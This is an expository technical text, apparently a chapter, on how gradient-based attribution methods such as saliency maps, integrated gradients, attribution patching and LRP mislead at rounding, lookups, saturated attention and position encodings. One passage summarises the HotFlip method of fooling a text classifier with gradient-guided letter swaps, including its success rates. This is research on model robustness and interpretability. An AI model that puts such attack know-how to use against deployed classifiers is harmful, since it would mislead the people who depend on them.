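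The last row of the table, selecting the largest few of a set of numbers, is a mixed case. The selected numbers receive a gradient because their values reach the output. The others get zero, even if they were very close to being selected. For example, if the two largest numbers are selected from 7, 5 and 4.99, adding 0.02 to the third selects it instead of 5. The output barely changes if it is the sum of the selected numbers, but it can change completely if the selection determines which part of an image a network processes, as in some game-playing agents.

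A gradient can also be nonzero and still miss a jump. For example, if *f* equals *x* below 5 and *x* + 100 from 5 upwards, its gradient at *x* = 4.9 is 1. Based on that gradient, adding 0.2 to *x* should raise the output by 0.2, but it actually raises it by 100.2.

Integrated gradients also misses jumps. If a model rounds its input, moving along the path from 0 to 3.2 changes the output from 0 to 3, but the method gives the input a score of 0. This failure is detectable because the scores add up to 3 less than the change in output. Using too few steps along the path can also cause a shortfall, but taking more steps removes only that shortfall, not the one caused by a jump.

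### Words as addresses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an arbitrary number, so tokens with adjacent numbers needn't have similar meanings. The model first uses this number to look up the token's vector in a table. The vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. No gradient reaches the token's number, so people compute saliency on the vector and combine its many scores into one score per token. That score describes how the model's output changes when the vector moves a tiny distance, usually to a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

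Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, write the lookup as a one-hot vector multiplied by the table. Their score is the gradient for the entry that is 1, which equals the dot product of the word's vector and the gradient on that vector. This is gradient times input again, so it estimates the effect of replacing the word's vector with zeros, and a vector of zeros doesn't represent a word either. They discard the gradients for the entries that are 0 because those belong to words that aren't in the sentence.

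Experiments by Ding and colleagues also show how unreliable the gradient at one exact point can be. For each word of a translation, they picked the source word with the highest score and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. For German to English with a transformer, the error rate was 77.7%. It fell to 36.4% when they used SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the word vectors and averages the gradients over the noisy copies. For a convolutional network, an older design, the same change reduced the error rate from 33.1% to 27.3%. Agreement with human alignments is not the same as causal effect, but such a large improvement from moving the vectors slightly shows that the original gradient described little beyond the exact point where it was computed. Ding and colleagues name saturation as one possible reason.

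### Estimating a swap

The entries that Ding and colleagues discard are the ones to look at if the question is what another word would do. The estimate is

change in output ≈ (new vector − old vector) × gradient,

where the multiplication again goes coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Suppose the score of a film review depends on the vector (*u*, *v*) of one word as 4 × tanh(*u*) + *v*, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The word is "good", with the vector (2, 0), and the gradient there is about (0.28, 1).

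| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (1, 0) | −0.28 | −0.81 |
| film | (0, 1) | +0.43 | −2.86 |
| bad | (−2, 0) | −1.13 | −7.71 |

All three estimates are too small in magnitude because tanh is nearly flat at *u* = 2. The estimate for "film" also has the wrong sign. The estimates still correctly rank "bad" as the most damaging replacement, which may be enough for some purposes.

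*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) needed only gradient estimates to fool a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter. One forward and one backward pass estimated the effect of every possible single-letter change. In one example, replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the prediction from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech". For attacks with several changes, the method recomputed the gradient after each one, since every change moves the input to a new point, and kept the ten most promising sets of changes as it went. With at most 10% of the letters open to change, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

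This is good evidence that the estimate finds harmful swaps, but no evidence that it finds all of them. An attacker needs only one working swap and can confirm it by running the classifier. A saliency map that leaves a word dark implies that no swap of that word would work, which an attack never tests. Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was also harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar vector and the same part of speech as the original word, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

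One method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the formula to choose which words to replace in a model's written reasoning, so that another model trained on the text learns as little as possible. Biologists have the same problem with RNA sequences, where the vocabulary is only four letters. Testing every single-letter change in a sequence takes three model runs per letter. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* compares these exact results with estimates from gradients, and finds that the quality of the estimates depended on the model's complexity.

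### Paths between words

Averaging the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients does, corrects for the flat spot in the example above. On the straight line from "good" to "bad" it gives exactly −7.71. But with real word vectors, most of that line consists of points the model has never had as inputs. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a bent one. At each step, the method picks a real word near the current point and shifts its vector just enough that every coordinate keeps moving in one direction, from the original word towards the baseline. The resulting points are closer to real words than those on the straight line, though they are still not words themselves.

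They masked the highest-scoring fifth of the words and measured the fall in the log-probability of the predicted class. On short film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, the fall was 0.95 for integrated gradients and 1.22 for the greedy version of the new method, and the average distance to the nearest real word dropped from 0.34 to 0.23. On longer reviews with RoBERTa, a larger model, the distance dropped from 0.71 to 0.48, but the new method did slightly worse, with a fall of 0.68 against 0.73. Staying near real words helped in most of their nine comparisons, but not all. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) is a later variant that spaces the points evenly before looking for nearby words.

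*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) also objects that the usual path moves all the words towards the baseline at once, so the model receives a half-erased word in a half-erased sentence. The paper's method moves one word at a time and keeps the others at their true values. By completeness, the scores of that word's coordinates, before any rescaling, must add up to the output for the original sentence minus the output with the word replaced by the baseline. A single run with the replacement gives the same number without computing a gradient. The path only adds a division of the effect among the word's coordinates, which few people need when the question is about the word.

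### Token scores in current language models

Gradients are still used because testing each word directly takes a separate model run per word. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses them in training models to solve maths problems. A reward model scores each step of a written solution. To find which words in the step contributed to the score, the paper defines a word's influence as the change in the reward when a "null" token replaces it, and estimates this for all words at once with the swap formula. Words with larger estimates then get a larger share of the reward.

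The choice of null token mattered. With a padding token, which almost never occurs inside a solution, the trained model averaged 53.8% over seven maths benchmarks. It averaged 52.5% with the average of all word vectors, 51.4% with a vector of zeros, and 50.3% with the marker that ends a response. The last result is slightly below the 50.6% it reached when every word in a step got the same reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end marker adds information of its own, since the reward model judges finished work. They also call the estimates potentially noisy, so they keep the step's own reward as a base. The improvement in training shows that the estimates are useful on average, though any particular low score may still be wrong.

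Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, want to shorten a model's written reasoning by dropping the words that matter least. They consider two ways to measure how much a word matters. One erases the model's internal state for that word and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. The other puts only that state into a run without any reasoning and measures how much more likely the answer becomes. On 100 chains of reasoning about maths problems, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), and their top 30% overlapped by 0.28, compared with about 0.30 for two random rankings. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to combine the two interventions. The disagreement also means that a word can be essential by one intervention and negligible by the other, even before a gradient adds any error.

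The method estimates both effects by multiplying gradients by the internal states, and it beat a method that uses only the size of the gradient. On school maths problems with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4% when the first method cut the text by 21%, compared with 11.9% when the second cut it by 9%. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying by the state.

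The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the test. A popular test erases words at random, each with a probability that depends on its score, and measures how much the output changes. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that methods with different average scores then erase different amounts of text, so a method can win by erasing more. After they adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, no method dominated when the test kept the important words, though their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed them. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected test, so the objection applies to the large advantage over integrated gradients that they reported for HETA.

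In a second test, Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a passage that contains the answer to a question. Integrated gradients gave slightly more weight to the story than to the passage in all four models, while HETA favoured the passage. The size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret because its scores for each model lie between 4.25 and 5.10, although by the stated definition a method whose weights are non-negative and sum to one cannot score above 1.

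Gradients can't be computed for a model whose internals are hidden, so *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps each word for one of its nearest neighbours and compares samples of the model's output before and after. This tests real word substitutions, but only local ones, because a word's nearest neighbour often means nearly the same thing. An answer that stays the same when "big" is replaced with "large" may change when it is replaced with "small".

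### Softening the choice

We can at least take a gradient with respect to a word's vector. For a choice with no such vector, the usual fix is to replace the jump with a smooth mixture of the options. A softmax turns the options' scores into weights that add up to 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature *T* before the softmax controls how concentrated the weights are. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the option with the highest score. Suppose three options have the values 10, 40 and 20 and the scores 1, 2 and 0. The original operation picks the option with the highest score, so it returns 40.

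| Temperature | Output | Gradient for the winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 39.999 | 0.014 |
| real operation | 40 | 0 |

The scores now have gradients, but the temperatures that give the most useful gradients also give outputs that the real operation never produces. As the output gets closer to the real operation's output, the gradient shrinks toward zero.

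The same idea can give an address a gradient. In the table from the start of this section, we can make each cell count less the further it is from the address, with a weight proportional to e^(−*d*²) for a cell at distance *d*. Attention in transformers is a similar kind of soft lookup. At address 1, the blurred read returns 30.0 and the gradient for the address is 6.7. This is more useful than a zero gradient, but its positive sign is misleading, because moving to address 2 lowers the table's result from 40 to 20 and only address 3 raises it.

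The blurred gradient depends mostly on the difference between the cells above the address and the cells below it. If the table is (20, 40, 20) and the address points to the middle, the two sides cancel and the gradient is zero at every temperature, even though moving the address one cell either way halves the result. A blur makes sense when neighbouring cells hold related things, such as neighbouring positions on a screen, but neighbours in a table of word vectors or a console's memory are often unrelated.

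For a yes-or-no choice, the smooth substitute is a sigmoid gate. Let *z* be how far the input is above the threshold. The real step returns 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it isn't, and the gate returns sigmoid(*a* × *z*), where *a* sets the sharpness. Its slope is *a* × *g* × (1 − *g*), with *g* standing for the gate's output. At *z* = 0.25:

| Sharpness *a* | Gate output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
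| 6 | 0.82 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.13 |

Raising the gate's sharpness from 2 to 6 brings it closer to the real step and increases the slope. A sharpness of 20 brings it closer still, but saturates the gate and removes most of the gradient.

No single sharpness suits every gate, because the slope is greatest when *a* is about 1.54 divided by the input's distance from the threshold. Suppose two gates have inputs 0.25 and 1 above their thresholds, and flipping either gate changes the output equally. With *a* = 1, their slopes are 0.25 and 0.20, so they look about equally important. With *a* = 6, the slopes are 0.895 and 0.015, so the first looks sixty times as important as the second. Maier and colleagues recommend a sharpness of 6, but the branch conditions in their console are exact bits, so *z* is 1 or −1 and the slope is only 0.015.

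### Keeping the exact value

Softened values also cause errors inside a program, where one wrong number leads to others. Maier and colleagues ran Space Invaders with blurred memory reads and softened branches. At a temperature of 0.14, the softened run matched the real one for all 3,000 instructions they tested. At 0.15 it went wrong at instruction 803, and at 0.18 it went wrong at instruction 2.

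The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the exact value in the forward pass and the smooth one only for the gradient. In code it is one line:

soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

Here "hard" is the result of the real operation, "soft" is its smooth substitute, and "stopgrad" returns its input unchanged, but the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel and leave the hard value. In the backward pass, the bracketed term is constant, so the gradient is that of the soft value. With *z* = 0.25 and *a* = 6, the soft value is 0.82 and the hard value is 1, so the output is 0.82 + 0.18 = 1 and the gradient is 0.895.

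The simplest substitute for rounding when computing the gradient is *x* itself. Mikulik and Hessel's example still rounds 3.2 to 3.0, but its gradient is 1.0 instead of 0.0. This substitution is common in networks that store their numbers at low precision to save memory, because a zero gradient would prevent training from changing the rounded numbers. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) reports that it works surprisingly well at high precision, given how little theory supports it, but poorly at low precision, where the rounding steps are larger.

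### Why a non-zero score needs checking too

The result is a surrogate gradient, the gradient of a substitute that somebody chose. Maier and colleagues prove that their console computes exactly the same values with and without the smooth parts, but note that its gradients are not derivatives of the real machine. The threshold above outputs 1 whichever substitute one uses. The score at *z* = 0.25, however, is 0.47, 0.895 or 0.13 for the three gates, 1 for a straight line with slope 1, and 0 for a ramp that climbs from 0 at *z* = −0.2 to 1 at *z* = 0.2. An input can therefore be bright on one map and black on another even though the network is the same.

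With a surrogate gradient, a non-zero score also no longer proves that the output depends on the input. For example, suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the output is 0.3 × *x* rounded to the nearest whole number. The output is always 0, but the straight-through estimator still gives *x* a score of 0.3.

Even a well-chosen gate can mislead when the steps after the threshold are curved, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes in the threshold's result, which can only flip between 0 and 1. Let *h* be that result, currently 1, and let the network's output be 2*h* − *h*². Flipping *h* to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at *h* = 1 is zero, and the chain rule multiplies the gate's contribution by that slope, so the input gets a score of zero. If the output is (*h* − ½)² instead, the slope at *h* = 1 is 1 and the input gets a positive score, although the output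 is ¼ whether *h* is 0 or 1.

If the rest of the network is linear in *h*, the slope equals the effect of the flip and this problem goes away. Hooper and Shekhovtsov, in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, similarly require the estimators they study to be right on average when the loss is linear. Beyond that requirement, they trade bias (the average error) against variance (the scatter from one estimate to the next). Estimating slopes from actual changes in the output avoids the bias, as *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* notes, but takes much more computation. That extra computation matters in training, which needs millions of gradients and can tolerate errors that mostly average out. Someone asking about one input of one network can't rely on averaging, but can usually run the network a few extra times.

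Those runs take little compute when there are few options. Forcing a threshold each way takes two runs, and trying every address in a table of four takes four. Word swaps are harder because a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about a million single replacements. The gradient can still be used to choose candidates, as in HotFlip. Running the model on the top-scoring swaps checks whether their scores are accurate, and running it on a random sample of the rest estimates how many large effects the gradient missed.

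## Attention, cancelling effects and word order

Attention, the step that lets a transformer combine information from different words, works like a lookup that returns a weighted average of stored values. At each position in the text, the model computes three vectors from the current state of the word there: a query, a key and a value. The query acts as the address, and the keys act as labels on the stored values. The model multiplies a query by a key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get a score. After some scaling, a softmax turns the scores into the weights used to average the values. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* explains that queries and keys determine where an attention head (one of many such lookups running in parallel) reads from, and the values determine what it passes on.

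Suppose a query gives three words the scores 8, 0 and 0, and their values are 1, 0 and 0. The first word's weight is e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + 2) = 0.9993, and the output is the same because the other values are 0. The slope of that weight with respect to the word's own score is 0.9993 × 0.00067, or about 0.00067. If the word's key changes so that its score becomes −8, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 16 × 0.00067 = 0.011. The weight drops to 0.0002, so the output falls by 0.999, about 93 times as much. The slope is also small at a score of −8, only 0.00017, even though raising the score to 8 would give the word nearly all the weight.

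The gradient for the first word's value is 0.9993, which is correct, so a saliency map can still highlight that word. The map misses only the word's role as a key. This matters most for words that direct the lookup but aren't copied. For example, in the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", the model should answer "Jessica", which it can copy from earlier in the sentence. The second "Michael" only affects which name the model copies, but if a third name replaces it, nothing in the prompt favors Jessica over Michael.

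### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the internals of language models often need to measure how a single query or key affects the output. The direct method is activation patching, which uses two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They run the model on both, then run the first prompt again with one internal activation replaced by its value from the second, and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. Each component needs a separate run, and in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

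Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Like the estimate for word swaps, it multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared such estimates with exact interventions on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They recommend using the estimates to choose which components to test exactly, so they are mainly concerned with components that score too low.

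On the Barcelona prompt, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys in the largest model far too low. Replacing many of these changed the attention weights a great deal, as we would expect if saturation were the cause. The correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, the exact change in the weight is −0.999 and the gradient for the weight is 1, so the corrected estimate is exact. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes, because a new key changes only one score per query and the other weights keep their proportions.

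### Paths that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found a different kind of false zero among neurons. A neuron can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron's activation *a* contributes 10*a* directly and −10 × tanh(*a*) through a later unit that saturates. Moving *a* from 0 to 1 then has these effects:

| Path | Gradient estimate | True effect |
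|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 |
| Through the later unit | −10 | −7.62 |
| Total | 0 | 2.38 |

The estimate for the second path is only 31% too large, but the error is as big as the whole true effect.

To check this explanation, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A high ratio indicates cancellation, and the ratio in the example is 10 ÷ 2.38 = 4.2. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. For the three worst false zeros that their remedy corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

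Their remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. If the model in the example has 11 layers, blocking the layer with the saturating unit gives an estimate of 10 and blocking any other layer gives 0. The final score is 10 ÷ 10 = 1, which is less than half the true effect but enough to rank the neuron above components that do nothing.

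The full method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the softmax correction for queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for studying a single pair of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of GradDrop. For many prompts, they recommend the softmax correction without GradDrop for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

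They also provide a check for effects that the method still misses. The check patches random groups of components and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. The calculation assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, so it is least reliable when components compensate for each other.

### Two keys with the same value

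Attention itself can compensate in this way. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient for the score of word *j* as

*s*ⱼ × Σₖ *s*ₖ (*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ),

where *s* is a word's attention weight and *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The result is close to zero if one word has nearly all the weight, as in the first example. It is also close to zero if several words share the weight and all have the same *g*, which happens when their values are alike.

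Suppose the scores are 8, 8 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.9998. Lowering the first score to −8 leaves it at 0.9997, because the softmax gives the lost weight to the second word. Lowering both of the first two scores to −8 reduces it to 0.0007. The tiny gradients correctly reflect the small effect of lowering either score alone but, as with redundant inputs, not the large effect of lowering both. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and the data.

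Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass. It computes the slope of the softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example with two equal values, this raises the gradient for each of the first two scores from 0.00008 to 0.002. GIM also treats the model's normalisation factors as constants, because they rescale the remaining signals when one component is removed. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever two factors depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero makes the product drop by 180. Gradient times input gives a drop of 360, because it counts the full effect through both the query and the key.

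Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour of the whole model. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the importance scores, GIM and integrated gradients performed about equally well.

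For individual attention heads, however, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because GIM estimates what happens when several attention scores change together, whereas Zhang and Wang measured the effect of replacing one head at a time. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right estimate depends on the causal question, and that GIM naively assumes all the interacting scores change together.

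### Averages and second derivatives

Attribution patching can also score the connections between components. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 of these connections. This version, called edge attribution patching, fails completely when the output is measured with KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unaltered model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) avoids the problem by using other measures, such as the difference between the scores of two answers.

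Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply integrated gradients instead, blending the word vectors of the two prompts in five steps. KL divergence then works too, because its gradient is not zero at the blended inputs. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the circuits they found this way preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from single gradients, though circuits based on exact interventions were sometimes better.

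The path between the prompts can also be flat in places. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one connection in GPT-2 and found gradients near zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They use gradients to choose a different path, and report circuits that are up to 17.7% more faithful. However, flat stretches hardly affect an exact average, so they do harm mainly by using up some of the five steps. The new method also multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change in activation, although its path is not straight, so its scores may not add up to the change in output. The better circuits suggest that the method ranks connections well, but its scores are harder to interpret as effects.

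Zhang and Wang add a second derivative in the direction of the replacement. For large changes, they divide the replacement into several steps and correct each one. The table shows these methods applied to the two examples from earlier in this section, with five steps for methods that use them.

| Estimate | Fall when the attention score drops from 8 to −8 | Rise with two cancelling paths |
|---|---|---|
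| Gradient | 0.011 | 0 |
| Average of five gradients | 0.99 | 1.83 |
| First and second derivatives | 0.096 | 0 |
| First and second derivatives in five steps | 1.15 | 2.33 |
| True effect | 0.999 | 2.38 |

A single correction helps little in the first example and does nothing in the second, where the first and second derivatives are both zero at the starting point. Both methods work much better when they take gradients at intermediate points.

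In real models, the benefit varied widely. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 on prompts like the one about Michael and Jessica, the error was 18% with plain attribution patching, 12% with a single correction and 3% with five steps. For Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% in all five models even with five steps.

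Such errors can distort rankings. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second-derivative term, relative to the gradient estimate, as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

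They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that earlier corrections are incomplete because they account only for the component. They tested whole heads and neurons, and left AtP\* out of the comparison because it works at a different level of detail. The results therefore aren't evidence against recomputing the softmax for a query or key, where the saturated step comes immediately after the component.

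A simpler approach is to measure the effects of some components exactly by intervening on them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) does this for a small sample and uses the median error to correct the estimates for the other components. The median can't reveal one saturated key among hundreds of components with accurate estimates. But over many prompts of the same task, the method also learns each component's recurring errors, so it could find a key that is saturated on most of those prompts.

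### How word order enters a transformer

Attention does not account for word order by itself. If the model adds no information about position and every word can attend to every other, reordering the words changes the order of the results but not the result for each word. For example, each word gets the same result in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

The older way to represent word order is a table with one learned vector for each position. The model uses a word's position number to look up a vector, then adds it to the word's own vector. This lookup is not differentiable with respect to the position number, so no gradient reaches that number. Most current language models instead rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score then depends on the difference between the two angles, which is proportional to the distance between the words.

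For example, suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and the angle between them grows by 30 degrees per position of distance. The score is 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 6. Real models rotate different pairs of coordinates at different speeds. If we treated distance as a continuous number, the score would have a gradient with respect to it. But that gradient is zero at distances 0 and 6, where the cosine is flat, even though moving from one to the other changes the score from 1 to −1.

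Scores that cover only the word vectors can leave out what position contributes. Suppose a word has the vector (2, 0), its position has the vector (0, 3), and the output is the second coordinate of their sum, which is 3. The gradient with respect to the sum is (0, 1). Gradient times input gives the word 0 and the position 3, so a map of word scores is blank. But moving the same word to a position with the vector (0, −3) changes the output from 3 to −3. The plain gradient has length 1, so it gives the word a nonzero score, but it is the same for both vectors and can't show whether the word or its position matters.

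### Giving positions a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of attribution methods that pass the output backward through the network as "relevance", dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs. Ideally, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that in transformers, some of these methods hold the attention weights fixed and pass relevance only through the values, while another, AttnLRP, also passes it through the softmax to the queries and keys. Methods that hold the weights fixed always assign zero relevance to anything that affects the output only by directing attention.

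Including the softmax can still make the scores worse. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared the scores from both approaches with the effect of removing each word. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, which includes the softmax, and 0.52 for a method that treats the attention weights as fixed. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

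Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that all these methods ignore position. Their method extends AttnLRP by giving each position its own share of the relevance, which it then adds to the score of the word or image patch there. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier with learned position vectors, positions received 17%, 22% and 9% of the total. For language models, Bakish and colleagues tested how well the scores identified the words that sustain a prediction (higher is better):

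| Test | AttnLRP | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The combined scores were best in all three tests, but by small margins. The results for images were mixed. The combined method preserved the prediction better than AttnLRP for every model size when Bakish and colleagues masked the least relevant patches first, but it did worse in half of the cases when they masked the most relevant patches first.

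Surprisingly, position alone does about as well as AttnLRP in language models, but this may have little to do with word order. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and the method gives each rotation half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query and key. The split is the same whether the attention score depends on the distance between the words or on the words themselves. The "position only" score therefore largely measures how relevant a word's queries and keys are. In DeiT, which uses learned position vectors, the split does depend on what the position vector contributes, so the percentages there are better evidence.

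The theoretical arguments are weaker than the experiments. To prove that existing methods fail, Bakish and colleagues construct a small attention layer in which only position is supposed to matter. Every word has the same value, *b*, and the proof uses the raw attention scores as weights, without the softmax. With the softmax, the weights add up to 1, so the output is *b* wherever the words are. Neither the words nor their positions affect the output in that case, so the map of zeros that Bakish and colleagues present as a failure is correct.

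Suppose an attention head gives 0.999 of its weight to the previous word and 0.001 to the current one, and the two words have values 1 and 0. If the word with value 1 comes first, the output at the second word is 0.999. Swapping the words lowers it to 0.001. A saliency map that follows only the values correctly highlights the first word but doesn't show that its position was essential. A separate score for position may not show this either, because AttnLRP passes relevance through the saturated softmax with a linear approximation, so very little would reach the position.

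Another proof is meant to show that the new rules conserve relevance in models with rotations, but it assumes that the standard rules already conserve it before positions get a share. *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance in an image model, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were fixed. Even if the assumption held, the final scores would not conserve relevance, because Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive contributions.

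Most importantly, none of the tests changed a word's position. Masking a word shows whether its presence matters, but not whether its position does. A direct test would keep all the words, give one of them a different position vector or rotation angle, and compare the change in the output with the position's score.

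## Inputs that decide where something appears on a screen

The position of an object in a picture can get a false zero for much the same reason as the position of a word. Suppose a program draws a bar three pixels wide, with a brightness of 1, on a row of pixels with a brightness of 0. It rounds an input *x* to the nearest whole column and starts the bar there. At *x* = 4.3, the bar fills pixels 4, 5 and 6. It fills the same pixels for any other *x* between 3.5 and 4.5, so the gradient of every pixel's brightness with respect to *x* is zero in that range. At *x* = 4.5, the bar jumps one column to the right and the gradient doesn't exist.

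Each of the bar's three pixels has a gradient of 1 with respect to the bar's brightness, and this gradient exactly predicts the effect of a brightness change of any size. A saliency map of this program would therefore assign all the importance to the brightness and none to the column, although moving the bar ten columns changes six pixels and switching it off changes only three.

Linear interpolation gives the column a gradient by letting the bar cover parts of pixels. At *x* = 4.3 the bar spans 4.3 to 7.3, so it covers 70% of pixel 4 and 30% of pixel 7.

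| Pixel | Brightness with rounding | Brightness with interpolation | Gradient with interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.3 | +1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the bar slightly to the right uncovers some of pixel 4 and covers more of pixel 7. Every other pixel has a gradient of zero, which is right for small moves but often wrong for large ones. If *x* goes from 4.3 to 8.3, pixels 5 and 6 go dark and pixels 9 and 10 light up, although their gradients are all zero. Pixel 7 also goes dark, although its gradient implies that it will get brighter by 4.

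Suppose a network receives this row and outputs the brightness of pixel 10. At 4.3, the gradient of the output with respect to *x* is zero, because the network ignores the only two pixels whose brightness changes when *x* changes slightly. Yet moving the bar to 8.3 raises the output from 0 to 1. Even with interpolation, the gradient stays zero until the bar's right edge reaches pixel 10. Interpolation still helps, because averaging the gradient from 4.3 to 8.3 and multiplying by the distance moved now gives the correct effect of 1. With a rounded column, the average would also be zero.

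These zeros are the gradients for the number *x*, and a saliency map of the network's pixels can look quite different. Suppose the network computes where the bar is by averaging the column numbers, weighted by brightness. For a bar on pixels 4, 5 and 6, the average is 5, and the gradient for pixel *k* is (*k* − 5) ÷ 3. The middle of the bar gets zero, its two ends get −⅓ and ⅓, and the dark pixel 11 gets 2. These values are correct, since a little stray light at pixel 11 would move the average a long way. The map is therefore brightest in the empty background rather than on the object the network is tracking, where someone might expect it to be.

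### Reading a picture between its pixels

Max-pooling, a step in many image networks, has a similar problem. It divides a picture into small blocks and keeps the largest value from each. From a block with the values 2, 7, 5 and 1, it keeps the 7. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to the 7, because small changes to the other values don't affect the result. The location of the 7 is an argmax, so it gets no gradient.

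The missing gradient often does no harm. Max-pooling exists partly to discard small differences in location, and moving the 7 to another place in the same block leaves the result at 7. But it matters if a later step uses the location, for example to crop the picture around its brightest point. Gradients then reach the pixels inside the crop but not the choice of where to crop.

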